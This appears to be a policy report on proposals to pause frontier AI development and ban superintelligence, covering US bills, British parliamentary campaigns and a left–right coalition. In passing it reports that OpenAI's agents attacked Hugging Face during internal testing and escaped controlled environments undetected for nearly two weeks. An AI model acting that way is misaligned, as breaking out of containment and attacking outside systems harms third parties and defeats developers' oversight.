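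Company decision-makers, and individuals acting outside a company, could face fines and up to 20 years in prison if they recklessly broke certain provisions. The sponsors compare these penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Recklessness in American criminal law usually means ignoring a known, serious risk, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that an executive meant to build superintelligence. Employees without decision-making power could face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit assets and intellectual property connected with the violation. It could also be forced to dissolve and stop doing business permanently, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

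The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls for the same purpose. The government would have to pursue these agreements, but the domestic ban and pause would not depend on them.

### The pause and its threshold

The pause applies at a much lower compute threshold than the ban. It covers advanced AI systems, which The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes as generally those trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations. A limit on floating-point operations alone would miss the part of training that some chips can do in integer arithmetic.

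The department's secretary would adjust the figure every year. If the largest training runs keep doubling in compute every six months, the secretary would have to quadruple the figure each year to keep it in proportion to the compute those runs use.

During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was still unreleased. Models already on the market could stay there, but their owners could not retrain them. This would apply even to GPT-4, a 2023 model trained with about twice the threshold amount of compute. As The Standard describes it, the pause would also block harmless changes, and perhaps security fixes, unless the department's power to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities allows them.

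The pause would end once the department is fully staffed and has written safety rules, but neither condition has a deadline. Departments always have some vacancies, so much would depend on how strictly courts interpret the staffing condition. The president would appoint the secretary, which gives a president who dislikes the law some control over how long the pause lasts. Leaving posts empty would prolong the pause, so a president who wanted to end it would do better to fill them quickly with people who would write lenient rules and raise the threshold.

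After the pause, companies would need federal authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, which they can now build freely. Each model would also need approval before deployment.

### A company halfway through a training run

Suppose a company is training a model with as much compute as Grok-3, which used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, at a steady pace over 100 days. The company uses 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day and passes the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP early on the third day. The law takes effect on day 50, when the training run has used 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 23 times the threshold.

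The company would have to stop the run that day. It could not release the half-trained model or fine-tune it into a smaller product. It could probably keep the model, since the sponsors mention destruction only for superintelligence in their summaries. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so the company could later resume from day 50 without repeating the first half. But if the unfinished model showed one of the forbidden capabilities, the department could order changes to it or disable it.

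The company could still use the chips to run its existing products, or to train models below the threshold at about two days each. It would mainly lose time, and it could not plan around the delay without knowing when the department would open. Before resuming, it would need authorisation under rules that did not exist when it designed the model.

A chief executive who ordered the run to continue anyway would risk prison, and the engineers who kept it going would risk a ten-year ban from the industry.

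The effect on a smaller run would depend on how the law counts operations. A company that planned to use 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have used 0.8 × 10²⁵ at the halfway point, still below the threshold. If the law counts only operations already performed, the company could continue for almost another eighth of the run, stopping just short of 10²⁵. If it counts planned operations, the run would have to end immediately. Either way, companies would know the date in advance and could hurry to finish and release models first, which is the opposite of what the sponsors want.

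### How many members back a pause or a ban

At least three of the 535 voting members of Congress support both a pause and a ban: Sanders, an independent, and two Democrats, Casar and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, who was among the original sponsors of the House bill. The Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both were still in committee in November, when Food & Water Watch was using an online petition, *Congress*, to ask voters to press their representatives to sponsor the bills.

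A larger group has called for hearings with the chief executives of AI companies, a weaker step than a pause. Rep. Greg Casar's office lists at least 14 other House Democrats who joined him in this call, including Ro Khanna of California, Jasmine Crockett of Texas and Rashida Tlaib of Michigan. They are obvious people for campaigners to approach, though supporting hearings does not mean they would vote for a pause.

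Some current employees of the companies that the bill would restrain support it. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, quotes two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. Both went further than their employers' leaders, who had asked for slower progress. When Sanders introduced the bill, he argued that slowing down was not enough, saying that a driver heading for a cliff does not "just ease up on the gas pedal".

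### Bills with sponsors from both parties

Republicans have joined Democrats on bills that let development continue. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the earlier of two examples, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), on 29 September 2025. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists one cosponsor from each party, from Connecticut and Tennessee. The bill would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing programme for advanced AI within 90 days, and developers to take part and provide detailed information about how they trained their systems.

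A developer that refused could not deploy its system. The text on Congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of a violation, or at least $365 million a year. One of the largest companies might accept that as a cost of doing business if the government never sought more than the minimum. The prohibition applies to deployment, so a company could keep training a model it was not yet allowed to release. This is a serious gap for the risk exposed by the July attack, in which OpenAI's agents did their damage during internal testing.

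The second example is H.R. 9925, which six House members introduced on 23 July 2026. BillTrack50 lists three Republicans (Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin) and three Democrats (Scott Peters, Suhas Subramanyam and Lori Trahan). The bill came two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which was too soon for it to have been written in response. Its official title refers to federal oversight of both "development and deployment" of frontier AI (PolicySoup's *H.R. 9925 (119th) Congressional Activities*). The duties in BillTrack50's summary are transparency about risks, audits and incident reports, none of which would stop a training run. The bill would leave states in charge of areas such as consumer protection and the protection of minors, which suggests that it would override some of their laws on frontier AI.

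In September the bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Early that month, ten House members from both parties cited AI agents that had escaped controlled environments and asked the chamber's leaders to speed up pending oversight bills. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions their request alongside the Sanders–Casar bill, a very different response to the same incidents. Sanders and Casar wanted AI development to stop until supervision existed, rather than just faster action on supervision.

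Sanders had tried to slow AI by another route in March 2026, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. It would halt construction of AI data centres nationwide, unlike the local moratoria that towns and states have adopted. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), from Sanders's office, sets out conditions for new or upgraded centres. They could not raise consumers' electricity bills or harm the environment, they would need local communities' approval, and their builders would have to use union labour and forgo taxpayer subsidies.

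Most of these conditions concern the effects of the buildings, not those of the AI inside them. A national halt to construction would still eventually restrict frontier AI, because training runs could not keep growing without new capacity. It would not affect a run in an existing centre. The Sanders–Casar bill would stop that run immediately but allow construction to continue.

| Bill | Sponsors named above | Main limit | Would it stop a training run? |
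|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938, September 2025 | 2 Republicans, 1 Democrat | No deployment without federal testing | No |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act, March 2026 | 1 independent, 1 Democrat | No new AI data centres until conditions are met | Only by limiting future capacity |
| H.R. 9925, July 2026 | 3 Republicans, 3 Democrats | Transparency, audits and incident reports | Not through these duties |
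| S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, September 2026 | 1 independent, 2 Democrats | Pause above 10²⁵ operations and a ban on superintelligence | Yes |

### Objections and the sponsors' replies

The most influential objection in Washington has been that China would continue developing advanced AI while the United States stopped. Sanders responds that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", negotiated a nuclear treaty with the communist Mikhail Gorbachev. Sanders thinks American and Chinese leaders could do the same for AI.

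The comparison with Reagan supports the bill's permanent ban better than its pause. Reagan kept American missiles in place until the Soviet Union had agreed to give up its own, whereas the Sanders–Casar pause would begin before China had agreed to anything. If Scher and colleagues are right that a Chinese company could catch up in about six months, the length of the pause is crucial, and the bill does not set one. The permanent ban forbids something that nobody has yet built, so the United States would have more time to negotiate before the ban caused it to lose a lead.

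President Trump objects on economic grounds. He told the United Nations General Assembly in September that he would not stifle something that would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution". Sanders replied that Trump had very little understanding of the issue and was mainly worried about what a slowdown would do to the economy. That reply doesn't address the point about growth, and a pause of unknown length could well be expensive. Casar replied that superintelligence "could kill countless numbers of people", whether a person misused it or it escaped control. Whether someone thinks avoiding that danger is worth the lost growth will depend on whether they share his fear.

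Other critics call the sponsors alarmist. Sanders told reporters he would rather be called an alarmist than be "a father or grandfather who is asleep at the wheel". That is a sound argument for precaution when a disaster is plausible, but it supports mandatory testing as much as a pause. His better argument for a pause is the companies' record. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had broken out, and a testing law is of limited use if a developer can't tell what its own systems are doing.

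After Ansari called for a pause in November, an X user who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider, because medical research with AI might save his life (Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*). Under the bill, researchers could still use models already on sale and any new model below 10²⁵ operations. But the bill would delay larger general-purpose models, which would harm some patients if those were the models that found treatments.

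### After the midterm elections

Sanders and Casar had said before the midterm elections that the bill should be a top priority if Democrats won both chambers. Democrats won both on 3 November, and the next day Ansari urged them in a post to put a pause, industry regulation and a superintelligence ban at the top of their agenda "on day 1".

The party's leaders, who will decide what reaches the floor, have not adopted her demand. Every bill that has not become law lapses when a Congress ends, so the sponsors must reintroduce theirs after the new Congress meets in January 2027 and find a committee willing to take it up. They have some advantage in the House, where Democrats will choose the committee chairs, who largely decide which bills get a hearing. Casar has also served on the Oversight Committee, which received the bill in September, and Ansari has served on two of its subcommittees.

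Passing the bill would be much harder. In the Senate, opponents can usually block a bill unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. If the president vetoed it, Congress could override him only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. The bill has no Republican sponsors and is far short of either number. Trump would very likely veto it. He said of superintelligence in September, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", and his Executive Order 14409 rules out the mandatory licences for new models that the bill would require.

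Trump's term runs until January 2029. Until then, the new majorities can do most through steps that don't need his signature, such as holding the hearings that Casar's group requested, compelling executives to testify and holding votes that put members on record. An oversight bill like H.R. 9925 has a better chance of becoming law, since that bill already has Republican sponsors, but it would also need either Trump's consent or the same two-thirds majority. Amodei's November proposal for a power to block individual models falls between the two kinds of bill and could attract members who find a general pause too drastic.

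A Democratic president might not sign the Sanders–Casar bill either. Two governors who may run in 2028 backed AI oversight in September. Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI the day before Sanders introduced his bill. The previous week, Gavin Newsom of California had signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. Newsom had earlier vetoed SB 1047, which was far milder than a pause.

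Sanders may be trying to influence the 2028 election as much as the next Congress. Axios judged in September that the bill, even if it failed, showed that he saw an audience for much more aggressive AI policy. In the Data for Progress poll that month, a clear majority of likely voters backed the bill's two main proposals. Candidates in the 2028 primaries will have to say whether they back them too, and their answers could add more supporters to the count than any committee action before then.

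## Legislators in other countries and former officials who back limits

Eight days after Bernie Sanders announced his bill, more than 70 members of the British Parliament signed a letter asking their prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence. Only three members of Congress are known to back both a pause and a ban, although signing a letter commits a legislator to much less than sponsoring a bill.

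ControlAI, a British group that wants to ban superintelligence, published the letter after 21 months of recruiting in Parliament. ControlAI often cites a larger figure of more than 125 British lawmakers, but those lawmakers signed a different text that does not mention a ban.

### The statement that 125 lawmakers signed

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It says specialised AI helps growth, science and public services, while superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It calls for Britain to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

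Labour made that promise in its 2024 election manifesto. Someone who wants only mandatory safety tests could sign the statement, so a signature shows support for oversight rather than a ban. ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, could confuse readers because it puts the number of supporters below a call to prohibit superintelligence.

The statement had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the House of Commons and the House of Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Fortune (2026) still reported more than 125 in July.

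ControlAI's list does not give parties. In May it named 44 members of the Commons (MPs), and matching their names to the results of the 2024 general election gives this breakdown:

| Party | MPs elected in 2024 | MPs on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 411 | 25 |
| Conservative | 121 | 3 |
| Liberal Democrat | 72 | 1 |
| Scottish National Party | 9 | 5 |
| Green | 4 | 4 |
| Plaid Cymru (Wales) | 4 | 4 |
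| SDLP (Northern Ireland) | 2 | 1 |
| Alliance (Northern Ireland) | 1 | 1 |

Every Green and Plaid Cymru MP elected in 2024 signed, but only 4 of the 193 Conservatives and Liberal Democrats did. The list does not give signatories' current offices, but at least one, Alliance Party leader Naomi Long, has served as a minister during the campaign. She became Northern Ireland's justice minister in February 2024.

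### From regulation to a ban

The September letter went further than the statement by asking Burnham to support a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel and to seek an international agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, counts 15 former ministers among the signatories, who came from parties including Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party. By May, 93 members at Westminster had signed the statement, so at least a dozen of them did not sign the letter.

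Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside the government make a short case for a new law. ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's head, Miotti, calls it the world's first bill to prohibit superintelligence. Sanders had announced his bill earlier but introduced it two weeks after Sobel's.

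The British bill would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the United Kingdom. Its definition covers AI that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*. This resembles the part of the Sanders–Casar definition about disempowering humanity. It has a practical weakness because a developer may not find out whether a model could defeat the authorities until the model exists. Much would therefore depend on the bill's other main power, to monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that someone could use to develop superintelligence.

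The government declined to support the bill. Its second reading, the first debate on its substance, was due on 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that the bill would get little further, because bills from individual members rarely become law.

Sobel had proposed a milder measure in March, an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as one likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. This was an oversight measure, since companies could have kept building more capable models until an emergency occurred. The government rejected the idea of a "kill switch". In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel urged the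 House of Lords to take up the amendment in the autumn.

### The Lords debate on a moratorium

The House of Lords discussed superintelligence on at least four days in January and early February 2026. On 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium. Ten people besides the minister spoke, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records. Five argued for a moratorium or prohibition, and four opposed one or doubted it would work. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not cooperate under Trump. This kind of debate does not end in a vote.

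The speakers did not divide by party. A Labour peer, two Liberal Democrats, a bishop and a former first minister of Northern Ireland with no party affiliation spoke in favour. Another Labour peer, a Conservative and two independents spoke against.

Hunt answered doubts about timing with the example of British embryo research. In the 1980s a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos, when scientists could keep them alive for only two days. Britain had a rule before it needed one, and researchers later benefited from the public trust it created. That limit worked within one country, but Hunt also cited the Chemical Weapons Convention, an international agreement that better supports his case.

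Lord Markham, the Conservative opponent, argued that North Korea or al-Qaeda could build superintelligence in secret more easily than a nuclear weapon, and that a "one-sided moratorium" would constrain the West. Part of this objection does not apply to Hunt's proposal, which was for an international moratorium. Al-Qaeda would struggle to obtain and hide enough chips for a frontier training run, although better algorithms would make that easier over time.

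Lord Tarassenko, an independent, also thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. He suggested consulting on a law that would require companies to submit their models to the government's AI Security Institute, which tests them under voluntary agreements. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, praised the institute's work on more than 30 models and would not speculate about legislation.

### Canada, Germany and the European Union

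ControlAI asks for more abroad than in its British statement. The German version of its *Campaign Statement* calls for an international "trust but verify" regime prohibiting superintelligence. It names "Canada" as the country that should negotiate this, evidently because someone copied the text from the Canadian campaign. By August 2026 ControlAI claimed the support of more than 30 Canadian lawmakers. The German page lists one supporter, the Social Democrat Matthias David Mieves.

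Canadian parliamentary committees have also heard from people who want limits. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, asked a House of Commons committee to prevent the development of superintelligence in Canada (Government of Canada). Another witness urged the country to prepare a treaty that the United States and China might sign once a crisis left them no alternative (House of Commons of Canada). Their testimony does not show whether committee members agree.

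The European Parliament voted for AI oversight in March 2024, when it passed the EU's AI Act by 523 votes to 46. Several European parliamentarians went further as individuals by signing the October 2025 statement, according to The Independent's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*.

### Former officials and the texts they endorsed

The best-known former officials signed the October 2025 statement, which asks for a conditional ban. Others endorsed weaker texts.

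| Name | Former post | Text | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mike Mullen | Chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff | October 2025 statement | Conditional ban |
| Susan Rice | US national security adviser | October 2025 statement | Conditional ban |
| Mary Robinson | President of Ireland | October 2025 statement | Conditional ban |
| Lord Butler | Head of the British civil service | ControlAI's statement and the September 2026 letter | Binding regulation, then a ban |
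| Lord Goldsmith | British environment minister | ControlAI's statement and the September 2026 letter | Binding regulation, then a ban |
| Baroness Foster | First minister of Northern Ireland | ControlAI's statement and the September 2026 letter | Binding regulation, then a ban |
| Lord Browne | British defence secretary | ControlAI's statement | Binding regulation |
| Viscount Camrose | British AI minister | ControlAI's statement | Binding regulation |
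| Darren Jones | British Cabinet Office minister | His own letter, September 2026 | Treaty on safe development |

Mullen's and Rice's signatures show that people who once ran American security policy can see superintelligence as a danger to their own country. The signatures are weaker evidence about the technical risk, because neither signatory is a specialist in it. Geoffrey Irving, who is a specialist, was chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute until recently. Sobel quotes him as saying that the best plan is not to build superintelligent AI yet.

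Jones asked for a treaty on "the regulated and safe development of superintelligence", adding that he did not want "a ban on innovation" (LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*). In his letter, he assumes that someone will build superintelligence, while the September letter to Burnham calls for preventing that.

Campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent figures support it, including Robinson and Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia. Lord Clement-Jones, who also signed, told the Lords in January that the call includes a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and "strong public buy-in". That wording comes from the October statement, and he may have conflated the two. The call asks governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 and leaves them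 to decide what those lines are. A red line could forbid building a certain kind of system or only a particular use, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons, so signing the call is not the same as endorsing a pause or a ban.

Burnham hopes that the G20 will sign an AI agreement in November 2027, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). An agreement then would come almost a year after the call's deadline.

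### Why so few signatories hold office

One explanation is that officials can't speak freely while in office. British ministers must support government policy in public or resign, so none of them could have signed the September letter after the government rejected the bill. Several supporters spoke up after leaving office. Hunt was an energy minister until May 2025 and asked about a moratorium eight months later. Camrose served in a government that preferred voluntary commitments to new AI laws, but City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reports that by December 2025 he wanted binding global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models. But AI also advanced in the meantime, and either man may simply have become more worried.

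Being out of government is not enough to make politicians support limits on AI. Neither Neville-Jones, a former security minister, nor Markham, a former health minister, asked for a moratorium. Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs have no ministers to defend, but they were less likely than Labour MPs to sign ControlAI's statement.

The other explanation is that campaigners recruit people who are free to sign. ControlAI sent unsolicited meeting requests mainly to peers and to MPs without government posts. About half the politicians it met who were not yet supporters then signed. In official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza found about one ministerial meeting with ControlAI and at least 530 with the AI industry and its allies. The assessment comes from members of a group that works with ControlAI, and it recommends giving ControlAI more money, so readers should treat its praise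 with caution, but others can check the meeting count against government disclosures.

The list may have so few ministers simply because hardly anyone asked them. Collective responsibility would probably have kept most of them off it anyway. Long is only a partial exception, because ministers in Northern Ireland do not have to defend the British government's policy.

Labour is the clearest example of a party whose position weakened in office. It promised binding regulation in 2024 but had not introduced a bill by September 2026. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), Sobel blamed competing priorities. Because Labour had promised oversight rather than a ban, its delay is little evidence of whether supporters of a ban would weaken their position in office. A better test would be a signatory who joined Burnham's government and then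 had to defend its rejection of Sobel's bill.

### What a signature commits a legislator to

Signing ControlAI's statement has no legal effect, and a signatory can vote against any particular bill without breaking a promise. Signing may still hurt a legislator politically, because it publicly links them to a warning about extinction that many voters would find strange. Sponsoring a bill or amendment is a greater commitment, because sponsors have to defend its definitions, powers and penalties. Of the 44 MPs on ControlAI's list, at most 12 put their names to the kill-switch amendment, counting Sobel.

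MPs sometimes have to defy their party when they vote. In 2011, 87 MPs signed a pledge for a referendum on membership of the European Union, and that October 81 Conservatives voted for one against their leaders' instructions. Signing carries less political risk than voting, but it can lead to a law if enough MPs sign and the government takes up the cause. In a campaign that began in 2005, 412 MPs, or 64% of the Commons, signed a motion for a climate law. The government announced a bill 18 months after the campaign started, and it became law in 2008. In May 2026, 7% of MPs were on ControlAI's list, and the text they had signed was less demanding than Sobel's bill.

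## The alliance of left, right and religious groups against superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Its signers included Mike Mullen, Susan Rice, President Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

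### The text and its two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" two conditions hold:

1. broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably;
2. strong public buy-in.

FLI did not specify who would decide whether the conditions are met, or whether a poll, a referendum or a legislative vote would show public buy-in. The words "not lifted before" allow a government to keep the ban after both conditions are met. People who want a permanent ban can therefore sign alongside people who want safety rules.

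The signers have different reasons, which Hardin (2026) collects in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The AI researcher Stuart Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early adviser to Trump, calls creating superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Better safety research could satisfy Russell, but perhaps not someone who thinks building superintelligence is wrong in itself.

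By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. FLI published no list of people who refused, so someone whose name is missing may have objected, been indifferent or not been invited. The White House was unsympathetic. Michael Kratsios, who directs its science office, had recently dismissed existential risk from AI, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Altman and Brockman showed their disagreement in November 2026 by proposing a ceiling on superintelligence instead of a prohibition.

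### The Pro-Human AI Declaration and the groups of 2026

In January 2026 FLI brought about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans, among them church leaders, union representatives, progressive organisers and commentators from Trump's MAGA movement. It deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that 94% of attendees approved even the least popular position. FLI had chosen the guests, so the figure shows that people from opposed camps could agree, but not how common such agreement is.

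They produced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles that FLI published on 4 March. By November, 908 individuals and 313 organisations had signed. The signatories eventually included someone from the industry, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. One principle repeats the October demand but uses "until" instead of "not lifted before", which implies that the ban would end once both conditions held. Another could matter sooner because it would forbid designs that let AI systems "autonomously self-improve", with no exception for systems that scientists consider safe.

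Many of the other principles concern everyday products. They would require safety tests and labels for chatbots, protect children from emotional manipulation, and deny AI systems legal personhood. Someone who signed mainly because of chatbots and children has therefore also endorsed a superintelligence ban. Combining these issues makes sense as a campaign strategy because the public ranks existential risk below job losses and damage to relationships, according to findings by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

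Humans First, which grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, tried to build an organisation on this kind of agreement. In March it held a cross-party meeting in a New York church. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* describes an audience that included engineers from AI companies and neighbours worried about electricity prices. A month later it became a conservative group under Amy Kremer, who had helped organise Trump's rally of 6 January 2021. She told the Washington Examiner that the cross-party version could not succeed in practice because left and right work differently and even use different vocabulary. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed the group's letter asking Trump to examine and approve the most powerful models before release (Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026)). This request was much milder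 than the ban Bannon had already endorsed.

Jordan Schachtel, a conservative writer, accused Humans First of repackaging a regulatory programme for the right. He has advised the Innovation Council, a political committee that promotes Trump's pro-AI agenda. Humans First did come out of the safety movement, but that does not show that the conservatives who joined it are insincere. Kremer says stories of chatbots manipulating children drew her in.

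Accounts of the Alliance for a Better Future, another conservative group, conflict. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, calls it "pro-AI", but its adviser Brad Littlejohn has compared unconstrained AI development to a runaway train, according to The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*. In September the group ran advertisements praising Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, for supporting "commonsense guardrails" (The Irish Times' *Maga base exasperated as Trump embraces AI* (2026)). The group seems to support oversight, but nothing in these accounts suggests that it wants a pause or a ban.

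### The partners' reasons and the measures they back

Bernie Sanders's concern about AI began with jobs and wealth. In December 2025 he said that billionaires were developing AI to enrich themselves, and asked, "What are they gonna do when people have no jobs?" (Bowden, in *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*). By September 2026 he was also comparing superintelligence to nuclear weapons. He wants a pause, a permanent ban and a treaty. Alan Minsky of the Progressive Democrats of America, which signed the Declaration, likewise objects to the concentration of wealth and wants basic protections to come before profits.

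On the right, distrust of technology companies mixes with national and religious concerns. Bannon warns of "techno-feudalism", in which ordinary Americans become "digital serfs", and Senator Josh Hawley condemns what he calls transhumanism, the idea that people should use AI to enhance their bodies and minds (Mint's *MAGA is divided over the promise and perils of AI*). Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of jointly trying to "supplant the human person and our families" (Hardin, 2026, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*). Hawley's bill would require federal testing. Bannon's demands have varied from a conditional ban to approval of models before release.

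Unions care most about work. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute signed the Declaration, but the AFL-CIO, the country's main union federation, did not. The Institute added a statement that supports the "spirit" of the principles and asks for eight policies, including stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and a say for workers in AI research, but not a pause or a ban. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, argued that her union had limited power to press lawmakers on child safety by itself, but that they would be nervous if it joined forces with other unions, churches and some conservatives.

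The religious signers support the conditional ban but welcome narrower AI tools. Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals hopes that AI will relieve suffering but fears that a race without "clear and morally informed parameters" would undermine that hope. Human dignity is more prominent in the Declaration than in Kim's or Moore's remarks, which are mostly about machines that nobody can control.

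Loss of control is also the safety researchers' main reason. Yoshua Bengio wants scientists to first work out how to design systems that cannot harm people, whether by accident or through misuse. FLI's president, Anthony Aguirre, has asked every country to take three steps, none of which is a compute cap: require licences before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and halt recursive self-improvement (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*).

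### One coalition or several

On 15 September 2026 FLI gathered nearly 300 people in Washington for a "Pro-Human Assembly". Sanders spoke first and Bannon directly after him, but WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) found "little sign of agreement" between them on how to regulate AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly, according to Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026). The table compares Sanders's and Bannon's demands with those of three other partners. A dash means the texts and speeches described here contain no such demand.

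| Partner | Who would impose limits | China | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders | A new federal department | A treaty to pause advanced AI | A national moratorium on new ones |
| Bannon | The president, by executive action | No American chips or technology; Chinese nationals out of the laboratories | – |
| Humans First | The president, by approving models | – | Protests against new ones |
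| Future of Life Institute | Every country, through licences | – | – |
| AFL-CIO Tech Institute | Federal, state and local governments | – | – |

Sanders and Bannon disagree most sharply about China. Bannon wants to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem" away from the Chinese Communist Party before the United States turns to rules at home (Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Isolating China and negotiating with it are compatible up to a point. During the Cold War, the United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union while negotiating limits on missiles, and the Sanders–Casar bill includes export controls. But an AI treaty would probably need inspectors and technical exchanges, which are hard to reconcile with a quarantine.

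They also disagree about who should act. Scripps News' *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* quotes Bannon as saying, "This is not legislation; this has to be executive action." An executive order would be quicker than a law, but it would depend on a president who calls the danger a hoax, and the next president could revoke it.

The Declaration's principles conflict on open models. Its opposition to monopolies is a reason to protect models that anyone can download, but a developer cannot shut down copies that other people run, so the demand for an off-switch favors restricting them. None of the partners has resolved this conflict in the texts described above.

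The groups are united against superintelligence, which nobody has yet built, but they split into several camps over rules for existing systems. The closest they come to a shared programme is requiring government approval before a powerful model is released. Sanders's department, Hawley's testing programme, Aguirre's licences and the proposals in the Humans First letter would all require some form of it. A bill limited to such approval would give up the pause, but it could keep more of the alliance together.

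### Data centres and the frontier

Left and right agree more readily about data centres, and in November local voters went against them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Gage's count. Some campaigners link this opposition to concerns about AI itself. In a December 2025 interview, Sanders raised a moratorium on new centres along with his fears about jobs and about people turning to chatbots for emotional support (Inquisitr's *Bernie Sanders On AI*). He sees a halt to construction as a way to slow the technology down.

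Kremer makes a similar connection on the right. In September she spoke at a protest in Berkeley County, West Virginia, where a developer plans a $4 billion data centre, and encouraged conservatives to push back against Trump's AI agenda. Her group is also organising a national "AI Data Center Revolt" bus tour. People who come to oppose a data centre hear a broader case against the AI industry. But her group's letter asked for AI models to require approval, so protesters she persuades may support oversight rather than a pause.

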